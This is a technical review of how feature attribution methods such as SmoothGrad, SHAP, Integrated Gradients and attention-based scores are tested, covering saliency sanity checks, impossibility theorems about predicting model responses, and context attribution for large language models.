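SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. All four methods highlight the tag in the spurious models, but they highlight it almost as strongly in models that ignore it. For dogs, the gradient highlights it more strongly in the models that ignore it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have little idea whether the model used it. No method reliably showed that the spurious model depended on the background blur, even when the tester knew where to look.

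The results with people were also discouraging. About 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps without a warning about spurious signals gave the normal model a median of 4 and the spurious model a median of 3, so they did not clearly reject it. A warning didn't lower the spurious model's median rating. The only group to reject the spurious model received both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper on the same problem, argues that some explanations may still reveal unknown spurious signals.

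Natural artefacts may be harder to find than planted ones, which are usually confined to one region. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one too, which seems right. But success on a watermark is much weaker evidence that a method will find a subtle difference between scanners. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers first train a model on a signal like the one they fear and check that their chosen method highlights it. Given the table above, developers should also run the method on a model that ignores the signal.

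### Scrambling the weights

A much weaker requirement is that the scores depend on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that an edge detector, which doesn't use the model, can produce maps that look like plausible explanations. The paper proposes two checks. One replaces a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the scores before and after. The other trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, and compares its scores with the original network's. If the scores barely change, they can't reflect what the network learned.

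The gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed as the network lost what it had learned. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. The absolute values still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a rank correlation close to zero for Integrated Gradients once the last layer was random.

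A method can fail the test even though its maps depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, and similar maps would then be correct. They designed tasks in which the two networks should respond to different parts of the image. In one, each image showed two things side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, marking the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. The gradient also passed, and Yona and Greenfeld concede that the revised test may be too weak to tell methods apart.

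Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further reasons not to rank methods this way. One lies in the similarity measure. SSIM compares two maps A and B patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the scores are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. Noise therefore gets nearly the best possible result. This favours the gradient, whose maps tend to be noisy in deep networks.

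The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves part of the model intact. Write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ stands for the lower layers and g for the upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to a feature, the output can't respond to it either, even after g is randomised. Accurate scores for that feature should be near zero before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike. Many modern networks also have connections that skip layers, and Binder and colleagues found that the outputs of one such network were clearly correlated with the originals after they randomised a layer. In their removal test, which replaced parts of an image with a blurred copy, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, whereas the randomisation test ranked the gradient higher.

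Even so, a method does not reflect a model's sensitivity if its scores stay the same when the model's responses change. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls passing the randomisation check necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Researchers still draw stronger conclusions from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and takes it as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", although random noise would also have had low similarity.

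## Can a score tell a user how the model will respond to a change?

A loan applicant usually sees the prediction and perhaps the scores, but can't run the model. The scores help with a decision only if the applicant can work back from them to the model's behaviour. The three functions that fit the same data when x1 and x2 are always both 0 or both 1 show the difficulty. At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, all three have an output of 1.4, and both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give them the same scores:

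| Model | Scores | Slope for x1 when lowered slightly |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.4·x3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | 0 |
| ½·(x1 + x2) + 0.4·x3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| x1·x2 + 0.4·x3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | 1 |

If x1 has a score of 0.5, the model may therefore respond strongly, moderately or not at all to a change in x1. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every method that is both linear and complete (its scores add up to the output minus the baseline output), including Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP.

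### A choice between two hypotheses

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses about what happens when one feature moves by up to δ and the others stay put. An applicant might ask about income:

- Hypothesis A: the output is higher, on average, for incomes just above the present one than for incomes just below it.
- Hypothesis B: it is not.

For a watermark on an X-ray, A could be that the output doesn't change at all within the range, and B that it changes by at least some amount ε.

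The user looks at the scores and picks a hypothesis by any rule, which may include tossing a coin. The true negative rate is the chance of picking A when A holds, and the true positive rate is the chance of picking B when B holds. Since the user doesn't know which model produced the scores, each rate is taken at its lowest over all the models that fit the hypothesis. (Bilodeau and colleagues call the two rates specificity and sensitivity, which is a different use of "sensitivity" from the one here.)

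Someone who ignores the scores and picks B with probability τ has rates of 1 − τ and τ, which add up to 1. The theorem is that, for any complete and linear method and any rule based on its scores,

guaranteed true negative rate + guaranteed true positive rate ≤ 1

So no rule can guarantee more than guessing does. The result extends to groups of features, and it rests on two assumptions.

The first condition is that the baseline must sometimes take values outside the range the user is asking about. A baseline of zero meets this condition if zero is more than δ away from the feature's current value. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside the range is enough.

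The second condition is that the class of models the user thinks possible must contain functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and consist of straight pieces further away. Reasonably large networks of the common ReLU type, which compute functions made of straight pieces, meet this condition. Linear models don't, because a linear function's behaviour near the input fixes its behaviour everywhere.

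The theorem does not cover the observational version of SHAP, for which Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result but have not proved one. It also excludes on-off features, because it assumes features that can vary continuously or at least take more than a few values. Shapley values for on-off features can still mislead in the same way. For example, a function of two on-off features might be 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. When both are on, each has a Shapley value of zero, because it raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second. Yet switching off either one changes the output from 0 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

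### The proof changes the model far from the input

Linearity, in the sense used here, applies when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, f1(x1) + … + fn(xn). Each feature's score must then be the score its own function would get alone. A function of one feature has only one score, so completeness fixes it:

score of xⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

The score depends on the function's value at the input and on its average over the baseline. Neither determines whether the function is rising or falling at the input.

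A model with one feature is enough to see what follows. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose the user asks about values between 0.5 and 1.5. Compare

f(x) = x and f(x) = min(3x, 2 − x)

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives both a score of 1. But the first rises throughout the range, while the second peaks at x = 0.5 and falls after that. A user who knows the prediction as well as the score still can't tell the two functions apart, because their predictions are also equal.

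The general proof works the same way. It starts with any behaviour inside the range and extends the function outside it with a straight line. Changing the line's slope changes the average over the baseline, and therefore the score, without changing the behaviour inside the range. The right slope can produce any score, so for any two behaviours A and B, there are two models with identical scores. If the user's rule picks B with probability p on seeing those scores, its true positive rate can't exceed p and its true negative rate can't exceed 1 − p, so their sum can't exceed 1.

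Conversely, the same construction shows that two models that behave identically near the input can have very different scores. The failure doesn't require any interaction between features, because the models in the proof are sums of one-feature functions.

### How often is the sign wrong?

A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at a very simple family of models. One member is

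f(x) = x² − x, at the input x = 1

Suppose the baseline values are symmetric around zero and their squares average 0.6. The average output over the baseline is then 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, and the output at x = 1 is 0, so the score is −0.6. The slope at x = 1 is 2·1 − 1 = +1. A user who took the negative score to mean that lowering x raises the output might lower x slightly, and the output would fall.

The whole family is f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a varies from model to model. At x = 1, with baseline values that average zero,

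score = a·(1 − m) − 1 and slope = n·a − 1

where m is the average of xⁿ over the baseline. The slope is positive when a is above 1/n, but the score is positive only when a is above 1/(1 − m). The two signs disagree for every a in between. With n = 2 and m = 0.6, that means every a from 0.5 to 2.5, which is 30% of models if a follows a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any m between ½ and 1 the sign is wrong for more than a quarter of the models and fewer than half.

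Their statement leaves out the condition that the baseline averages zero, although the proof uses it. Without that condition, the result can fail. For example, if every baseline value were 0.8 and n were 2, the signs would disagree for only about 2% of the models.

A user who knew that the model belonged to the family a·x² − x could solve for a from the score of −0.6, get a = 1, and correctly conclude that the slope is +1. The score is therefore enough to find the slope within this family, and the only mistake is to read the score's sign as the slope's direction. Under the main theorem, by contrast, the class of possible models is too large for any reading of the scores to work.

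### Why the gradient works for small changes

The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Potyka and colleagues also proved that the gradient gives the right answer for a small enough change. Making the change smaller doesn't help with Integrated Gradients and SHAP, because their scores still depend on the output at a baseline that may be far away.

The gradient can also fail for larger changes. At x = 0.4, the function x² − x has a slope of −0.2. Increasing x by less than 0.2 lowers the output, but increasing it by 1 raises the output from −0.24 to 0.56.

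The gradient can tell a user how the output will respond if the change in a feature is small enough. Suppose the slope changes by at most β for each unit the feature moves. A straight-line estimate from the gradient is then off by at most ½βδ² over a distance δ. If δ is below ε/(2β), a user can always distinguish a case where the output can change by more than εδ within that distance from one where it can change by at most εδ/2. For x² − x, β is 2, so with ε = 0.1 the gradient is reliable for this purpose when the change is less than 0.025.

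Bilodeau and colleagues state their version of this result without the limit β. Without it, the result holds for each model separately, but, as they note, no single distance works for a whole class. For any distance the user picks, a rich class contains a model that is flat at the input and climbs steeply just inside that distance.

### Eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested networks trained on five tabular datasets (the origin of wines, credit approval, chess positions, the location of proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three small-image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and computed scores for 20 test inputs.

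To find the true response, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the model on each. They used the score to predict whether raising the feature gives a higher output than lowering it, and the size of the score to predict whether the output varies unusually much. They tried 40 cut-offs for each prediction and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

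SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for the gradient at a point to describe how the model behaves over a wider area.

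The first task is a weak test of whether trained networks resemble the worst cases in the theorem, because SHAP would fail it even on a linear model. As with the patient's body mass index, the sign of a linear model's SHAP score matches the slope only when the feature is above its average, which happens about half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues say that every method recovers a linear model's behaviour exactly, but this requires dividing the score by the feature's distance from the baseline, which their test did not do.

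This probably also explains why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with every feature's baseline set to its average than with every baseline set to its minimum. No feature can be below its minimum, so on a linear model the minimum baseline always gives the right sign. The second task ignores signs, so the objection applies less to it, and the poor results there are better evidence against the scores.

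### Are trained models tamer than the theorem allows?

A guarantee over all models is a demanding standard. A rule could be right for 99% of the networks people train and still not meet it, because it is wrong for the other 1%. The theorem doesn't establish how common the bad cases are, and it may not apply if a user has good reason to think that a model is simple. The user needs a good reason because developers can deliberately build models with misleading scores.

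Later work asks how simple is simple enough. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, imagine a user who knows the kind of model and its prediction for one input, and then receives an explanation. They draw a random sample of other inputs. The explanation is informative if, with some probability above zero, it rules out at least one pattern of outputs on the sample that was possible before. The answer depends on the class of models:

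| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree | functions with limited slopes that change at a limited rate; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP (interventional) | decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | decision trees up to a known depth |

The result for SHAP holds because, apart from the model's average output, a SHAP score depends only on the model's outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. If the features are continuous, randomly drawn inputs will almost never share an exact value with it. A deep enough tree can therefore produce any outputs on the sample and still get the required scores by adjusting its outputs in thin slices of the input space that the sample misses. Adding more explanations doesn't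 change this, as long as their number is finite.

These results are stricter than Bilodeau and colleagues' in that they also apply to the gradient. But they depend on spikes and slices that can be arbitrarily thin, and they concern only what a user can rule out with certainty. Someone who thinks such slices are unlikely may still learn something from the scores, and Günther and colleagues leave that kind of inference to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can give useful hints for exploring data or finding bugs. They are concerned with medicine, lending and law, where people need to rely on the conclusion. Even there, being informative is only a minimum requirement, because ruling out a single pattern of outputs may not help answer the user's question.

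Enouen and Liu (2025) give the most direct reply to the impossibility theorems in *InstaSHAP*. They argue that a single SHAP value shouldn't be tested as if it were a gradient, because it gives the height of a curve and not its slope. They say the right object to study is the whole curve of SHAP values as the feature varies. For x² − x, with the same symmetric baseline, the score is −0.6 at x = 1 and −0.49 at x = 1.1. The difference of 0.11 equals the rise in the output. Enouen and Liu prove that such curves are enough to answer any question about the model if and only if its features don't interact.

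They are right about what the score means, and the formula in the theorem's proof is consistent with their reading. But a user who can compute a second SHAP value can also run the model at x = 1.1, and two runs give the same 0.11. Their reply corrects a misreading, but it doesn't make one score on its own any more useful for predicting a response.

As a practical check, Enouen and Liu also propose training an additive model (a sum of one-feature functions) on the same data. If it is as accurate as the original model, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. In their experiments, it was often less accurate. In classifying types of forest cover, the additive model was 72.4% accurate and an ordinary network 80.4%. In classifying 200 bird species, a model that added up separate contributions from image patches was 33.2% accurate, against 65.0% for the full network.

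Passing this check is less conclusive than failing it. When x1 and x2 are always both 0 or both 1 in the data, the additive model ½·(x1 + x2) + 0.4·x3 is exactly as accurate as min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.4·x3, but the two respond differently when x1 alone changes. Enouen and Liu use the observational version of SHAP, so their check concerns the model's behaviour on the data. A user planning a change that is unusual in the data needs further evidence.

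*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a theorem with a similar name about a different problem. It shows that when features are strongly correlated, no global ranking can match each model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features. ("Complete" in the title refers to ordering every pair, not to scores that add up.) The authors found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This helps users judge whether a ranking would survive retraining, but the average doesn't describe how any single model responds to a change. The paper also wrongly credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, since SHAP has both.

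### Running the model instead

If the provider can run the model for the user, the simplest way to find out how it responds to a change is to make the change and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this once the user has stated the question precisely. If an applicant asks what an extra $5,000 of income would do, the provider only has to run the model once more with that income added.

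In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) combine such runs with SHAP. They describe a doctor using a heart disease model to assess a patient. Among similar patients, the SHAP value for age rises with age, so the doctor would expect the predicted risk to rise too. But when the researchers varied only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age rose. Age also affected the SHAP values of other features, which a plot for age alone doesn't show.

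Their remedy is a card that accompanies the scores. It takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each patient's age, and draws the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two lines around the SHAP plot. The doctor can read the plot as an approximate guide to the effect of age if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart. The card is reliable because the lines come from running the model, not because of the SHAP values.

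Running the model on changed inputs can take less computation than calculating the scores. For tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues computed SHAP from 500 sets of features and 100 background examples, or 50,000 combinations for each input. They checked the model's true response with 20 runs per feature.

The number of model runs needed rises steeply when the user wants to know about every possible change to several features together. The model must also be limited in some way, because no finite number of runs can rule out a narrow spike between the tested points. Let L be the most that the output can change per unit of change in the features, where the size of a joint change is the largest change to any one feature. (Knowing L does not exempt complete and linear scores from the theorem, because its proof also works with functions of limited steepness.) Suppose L is 1 and the user wants to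 know whether moving a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more, or never changes it at all. Three evenly spaced tests are enough, because every value in the range is within 0.0084 of a tested one. If the output changes by 0.01 anywhere in the range, it must change by at least 0.0016 at one of the tests.

For ten features that can move together, such as ten pixels under a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest random tests and estimate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect such a change more than 90% of the time. Their calculation assumes that the largest change isn't near the edge of the range. If it is in a corner, where all ten features have moved as far as they can, random tests could need more than 22 million runs for the same chance. A regular grid with three values per feature is certain to find the change in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs. With 20 features, the same grid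 would take about 3.5 billion runs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features for any method that relies only on running the model.

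## Do the scores track how large language models use their prompts?

The number of runs becomes a practical obstacle with large language models. A prompt can hold thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each run takes far more computation than a run of a small classifier. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied agent tasks whose inputs averaged 12,374 tokens. For one answer to an input of that length, removing each token once would take 12,374 runs, and removing each pair of tokens would take about 77 million. Pairs matter because words often have their effect only together. In an example from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), masking only "never" turns the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" from praise into criticism.

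### Choosing the output to explain

A classifier returns a score for each class, but a language model returns text. Most researchers turn the text into a number by holding it fixed. They let the model answer once, store the answer, change the prompt, and compute the log-probability the model now gives to the stored answer:

F = Σ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the answer's t-th token. If F falls by 2.3, the stored answer has become about ten times less likely.

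*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) makes explicit that when the model scores each token, its input still includes the earlier tokens of the original answer. As a side effect, if the reasoning in those tokens already contains the answer, the model can copy it even after the passage that supplied it has been removed.

To explain a model's mistake, Tan and colleagues find the first wrong token and a token that would have corrected the answer, then attribute the difference between the two tokens' raw scores to the prompt. If the model's maker does not provide probabilities, a tester can generate new text from the altered prompt and compare it with the original output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does this, and its results depend on how the texts are compared. Methods that match words between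 prompt and answer did better when the test used cosine similarity, because the texts shared words.

### From attention weights to removing passages

Reading off attention weights takes almost no computation, so many researchers used them as scores. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, recount the dispute that followed. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that the weights correlated poorly with gradients, and that one could often change the weights without substantially changing the output. Serrano and Smith found that a weight predicted the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predicted it better.

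According to *SelfCite* (2025), ContextCite instead uses a removal method close to LIME. It removes random sentences from the context and fits a linear function to the probability of the stored response, with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. The fit takes at least 32 model runs and must be repeated for every new response.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use removals to learn which attention weights to trust. A transformer has many attention heads, which compute their weights separately, and the score is

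score of a passage = Σ θₕ · (attention from head h to the passage), summed over all heads

They chose the coefficients θₕ to predict the effects of 32 random removals on each of 2,000 training examples, which required 64,000 runs. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one run. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, these scores did about as well as a separate linear fit for each response, even on Phi-3.5-Mini, where averaging all the heads did badly. Attention therefore contains usable information about the effects of removal, but removals are needed to find which heads carry it. Deleting low-scoring passages also improved the model's answers to questions that combine facts from two articles.

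Two tests are common in this work. The top-k drop is the fall in the response's log-probability when the k highest-scored passages are removed. For the linear datamodeling score (LDS), researchers remove random sets of passages and compute the rank correlation between the summed scores of the remaining passages and the probability of the response. Like the correlation test of Ancona and colleagues, the LDS can't show whether the scores have the right absolute size.

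Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared four methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and three datasets:

| Method | How it scores passages | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | linear fit to random removals | 0.77–0.97 |
| AttriBoT | approximates removing one passage at a time | 0.75–0.94 |
| TracLLM | search combined with single removals | 0.64–0.82 |
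| TokenShapley | Shapley-style values and nearest neighbours | 0.11–0.56 |

Trinh and colleagues point out that ContextCite has an advantage here because it fits nearly the same quantity that LDS measures. AttriBoT's result is more informative because single removals can predict the effects of joint removals this well only if the passages' effects nearly add up. Both methods scored lowest on HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts, so the passages' effects are less likely to add up.

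Removal tests may also penalise a method for how much information its scores cause to be lost. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes this problem and adjusts for the expected loss.

### Passages the model doesn't need

A passage can support an answer and still get a score near zero if the model learned the same fact in training, because removing the passage then changes little. Trinh and colleagues give the example of documentation for an old version of the pandas software library. This is like the three-feature example with x2 stored in the model's weights. Testers can't remove x2 from there, so removing x1 has no effect.

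They fine-tuned models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and gave them questions with six passages each, three from the collection and three from outside it. They compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. The overlap was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. When they adapted the scores to tell the two kinds of passage apart, the results were close to chance.

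Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful, which seems too strong if a score is meant to give the effect of removing a passage. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the effects should change too, and none of the four methods was designed to identify what a model learned in training. But their warning matters for anyone who uses the scores as citations, because a passage with a score of zero may still be the best evidence for checking the answer.

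Passages can also duplicate one another. With the 32-billion-parameter model, keeping only TracLLM's top three passages preserved the full accuracy gain from the context, but removing those three eliminated only 44% of that gain.

### Tracing an answer through its reasoning

Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. This makes attribution slow, and existing methods tend to credit the reasoning instead of the prompt (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*). Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, also count the prompt's indirect influence through the reasoning. Suppose a sentence in the prompt has 10% of the direct influence on an answer and a reasoning step has the other 90%. If the sentence also has 80% of the influence on the reasoning step, its total share is 0.1 + 0.9 ×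 0.8 = 0.82. Including these indirect paths improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average. However, the shares can't be negative, so they can't show that a sentence made the answer less likely.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, do keep the signs. Their method works as follows:

1. Score the stored response with the original prompt, and again with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by end-of-text tokens.
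2. For each operation in the network, divide the change in its output between the two runs by the change in its input. This gives the average slope between the two runs, whereas the gradient gives the slope at one point.
3. When two changing quantities multiply each other, split their joint effect equally.
4. Combine the slopes backwards through the network and multiply by the change in each token's representation.

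The scores add up to the change in F. In the three-feature example, x1 + x2 rises from 0 to 2 while the first term rises from 0 to 1, so its average slope is ½ and the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.4).

The test measures the area under a 20-step deletion curve of the response's score, so lower is better. Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, and AttnLRP, a version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for transformers. These are some of the results for the model Qwen3-8B:

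| Task | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| Questions combining several facts (MoreHopQA) | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Finding two facts in a long text | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Finding eight facts in a long text | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |

DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. The test favours DeltaTrace because both mask with end-of-text tokens and use the log-probability of the same response as the output. A prompt full of such tokens is also off-distribution. The curve is scaled between the intact and the fully masked prompt, so the results don't show how much better a ranking could do. Normalised AOPC, which Edin and colleagues computed for smaller language models, instead scales between the best and worst rankings.

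Another check avoids the first of these problems. For the fact-finding tasks, Liang and colleagues knew which sentences contained the facts, so they measured how much of that text was among the 10% of tokens each method scored highest. With two facts, DeltaTrace recovered 67% of the text and FlashTrace 46%. With eight, the figures fell to 14% and 8%. Eight facts take up more of the 10% than two do, which may explain part of the fall, but DeltaTrace also did worse than FlashTrace on the masking test with eight facts.

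Tan and colleagues applied the attribution method AttnLRP to 926 real failures from four benchmarks. In one failure, a 0.6-billion-parameter model used a comma although the prompt forbade commas. The word "commas" in the prompt had no score against the mistake, but it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter version of the model. Masking an average of about two top-scored tokens was enough to change a wrong prediction, which is good evidence that those tokens affected it. But only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, had a clear wrong token and a replacement that fixed the answer. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. People also judged from the score maps whether an explanation was clear, and such judgments partly measure plausibility.

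### Groups of words

Kang and colleagues approximate the model with a sum of terms for groups of words, such as the pair "never" and "fails". The term for this pair raises the predicted sentiment when both words are present or both are missing, and lowers it when only one is present. Their method searches for the few groups with large terms, using masks based on error-correcting codes, and can handle about 1,000 inputs.

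Kang and colleagues tested the approximation on 10,000 new random masks per text. For long inputs, it reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score words individually. However, it still requires many runs, roughly 38,000 for 1,000 inputs with their settings. The method can also fail if many groups matter. *ProxySPEX* (2025) is designed to use fewer runs, but its experiments still take about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for a 100-word text.

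### Table rows written as text

Language models can also classify rows of a table if a program writes each row as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TabSHAP*, score each column for such a model. Masking only part of "age:50" could leave a malformed value, so they omit the whole field. They add up the probabilities of different spellings of each class, such as "Yes" and "yes", and measure how closely the result matches the prediction for the full row:

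v(S) = 1 − JSD(P_full, P_S) / ln 2

P_full is the class probabilities with all fields, and P_S is the class probabilities with only the fields in S. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and ln 2 when they don't overlap. The method samples up to 800 sets per row. A field's score is the average of v(S) over the sampled sets that include the field minus the average over those that don't. The method then subtracts the lowest score from every score and rescales the results to add up to 1.

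These scores can't show whether a field raises or lowers the prediction. Suppose the predicted probability of a high income is 0.6. If omitting education lowers it to 0.4 and omitting age raises it to 0.8, both omissions reduce the match with the original prediction, so both fields get credit. The lowest-ranked field always scores zero, even if it affects the prediction.

On datasets about income and heart disease, omitting fields in TabSHAP's order lowered the probability of the language model's predicted class faster than omitting them in a random order or in the order of SHAP scores for XGBoost, a model built from decision trees. This is a weak test because the XGBoost scores describe a different model. The TabSHAP and XGBoost rankings had a correlation of about 0.65 on the income data. A comparison with simple occlusion on the same language model would have been more useful.

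### Scores for features inside the model

Researchers also apply attribution methods to quantities inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express one layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features too, although the model computes them from the prompt. Many of them respond to a single recognisable theme.

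Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested scores for such features in GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a film review's sentiment from the features, and averaged each feature's attribution score over 2,000 sentences. They then steered the model by adding an amount to one feature, and measured how far this moved GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. These are the rank correlations across 116 features:

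| Score | With size of effect | With direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural probe | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Weight in the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

The three correlations above 0.25 in the size column and the 0.410 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right.

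At least for the linear probe, sampling noise is a simpler explanation for the failure on direction than a fault in SHAP. A feature's average score in that probe is its weight times the difference between its mean over the 2,000 test sentences and its mean over 100 background sentences. Both samples came from the same dataset, so this difference is mostly noise, and its sign is close to random. The noise doesn't affect the weight itself. Scores for single sentences avoid the averaging, but among features active in the sentence, their correlation with direction was still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one.

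The scores and the effects are also mismatched, because the scores explain a probe while the effects are changes in GPT-2's own output. Even perfect scores for the probe could therefore miss how GPT-2 uses a feature.

Steering also differs from editing the prompt. Changing a word alters the activations from the first layer onwards and can change hundreds of features at once. Steering changes one feature in the seventh layer and leaves the others unchanged, which can create a combination of features that no text would produce. A feature's steering effect therefore doesn't measure the effect of any particular word.

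Xie and Al-Moubayed edited the text in another experiment. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP scores distinguished features that changed from features that didn't with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a sentence's sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.520. They suggest a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

### Larger models and longer tasks

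Most of this evidence comes from small models. Tan and colleagues tested models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues tested models with 8 and 9 billion, and Trinh and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion. Kang and colleagues applied their method to a commercial model, GPT-4o mini, but only to its answer to one puzzle. The results may not carry over to the largest models, which could have learned more of a prompt's content during training and so depend less on any one passage.

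When a model works as an agent on a long task, removing a passage from its prompt might change its first action, and therefore everything it reads afterwards. A test that rescores a stored response keeps the later steps fixed, so it can't measure how the removal affects the outcome of the task. Measuring that would require rerunning the whole task for each removal, and doing so several times if the model's choices are partly random.

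## Which test should decide when the tests disagree?

Attribution methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, studied six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Users therefore need a way to choose between explanations, but the tests for choosing often disagree too.

### One model with three winners

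Some of these conflicts remain even when every result is exact. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model of four on-off features, all equal to 1, and a baseline of zero:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All but x1 | 8 |
| All but x2 | 17 |
| All but x3 | 18 |
| All but x4 | 19 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 |
| x2 and x3 | 7 |
| x1 and x4 | 5 |
| x3 and x4 | 6 |

They compare three lists of scores on infidelity over single removals, and on sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the top two features:

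| Scores | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | x1, x2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | x2, x3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | x3, x4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

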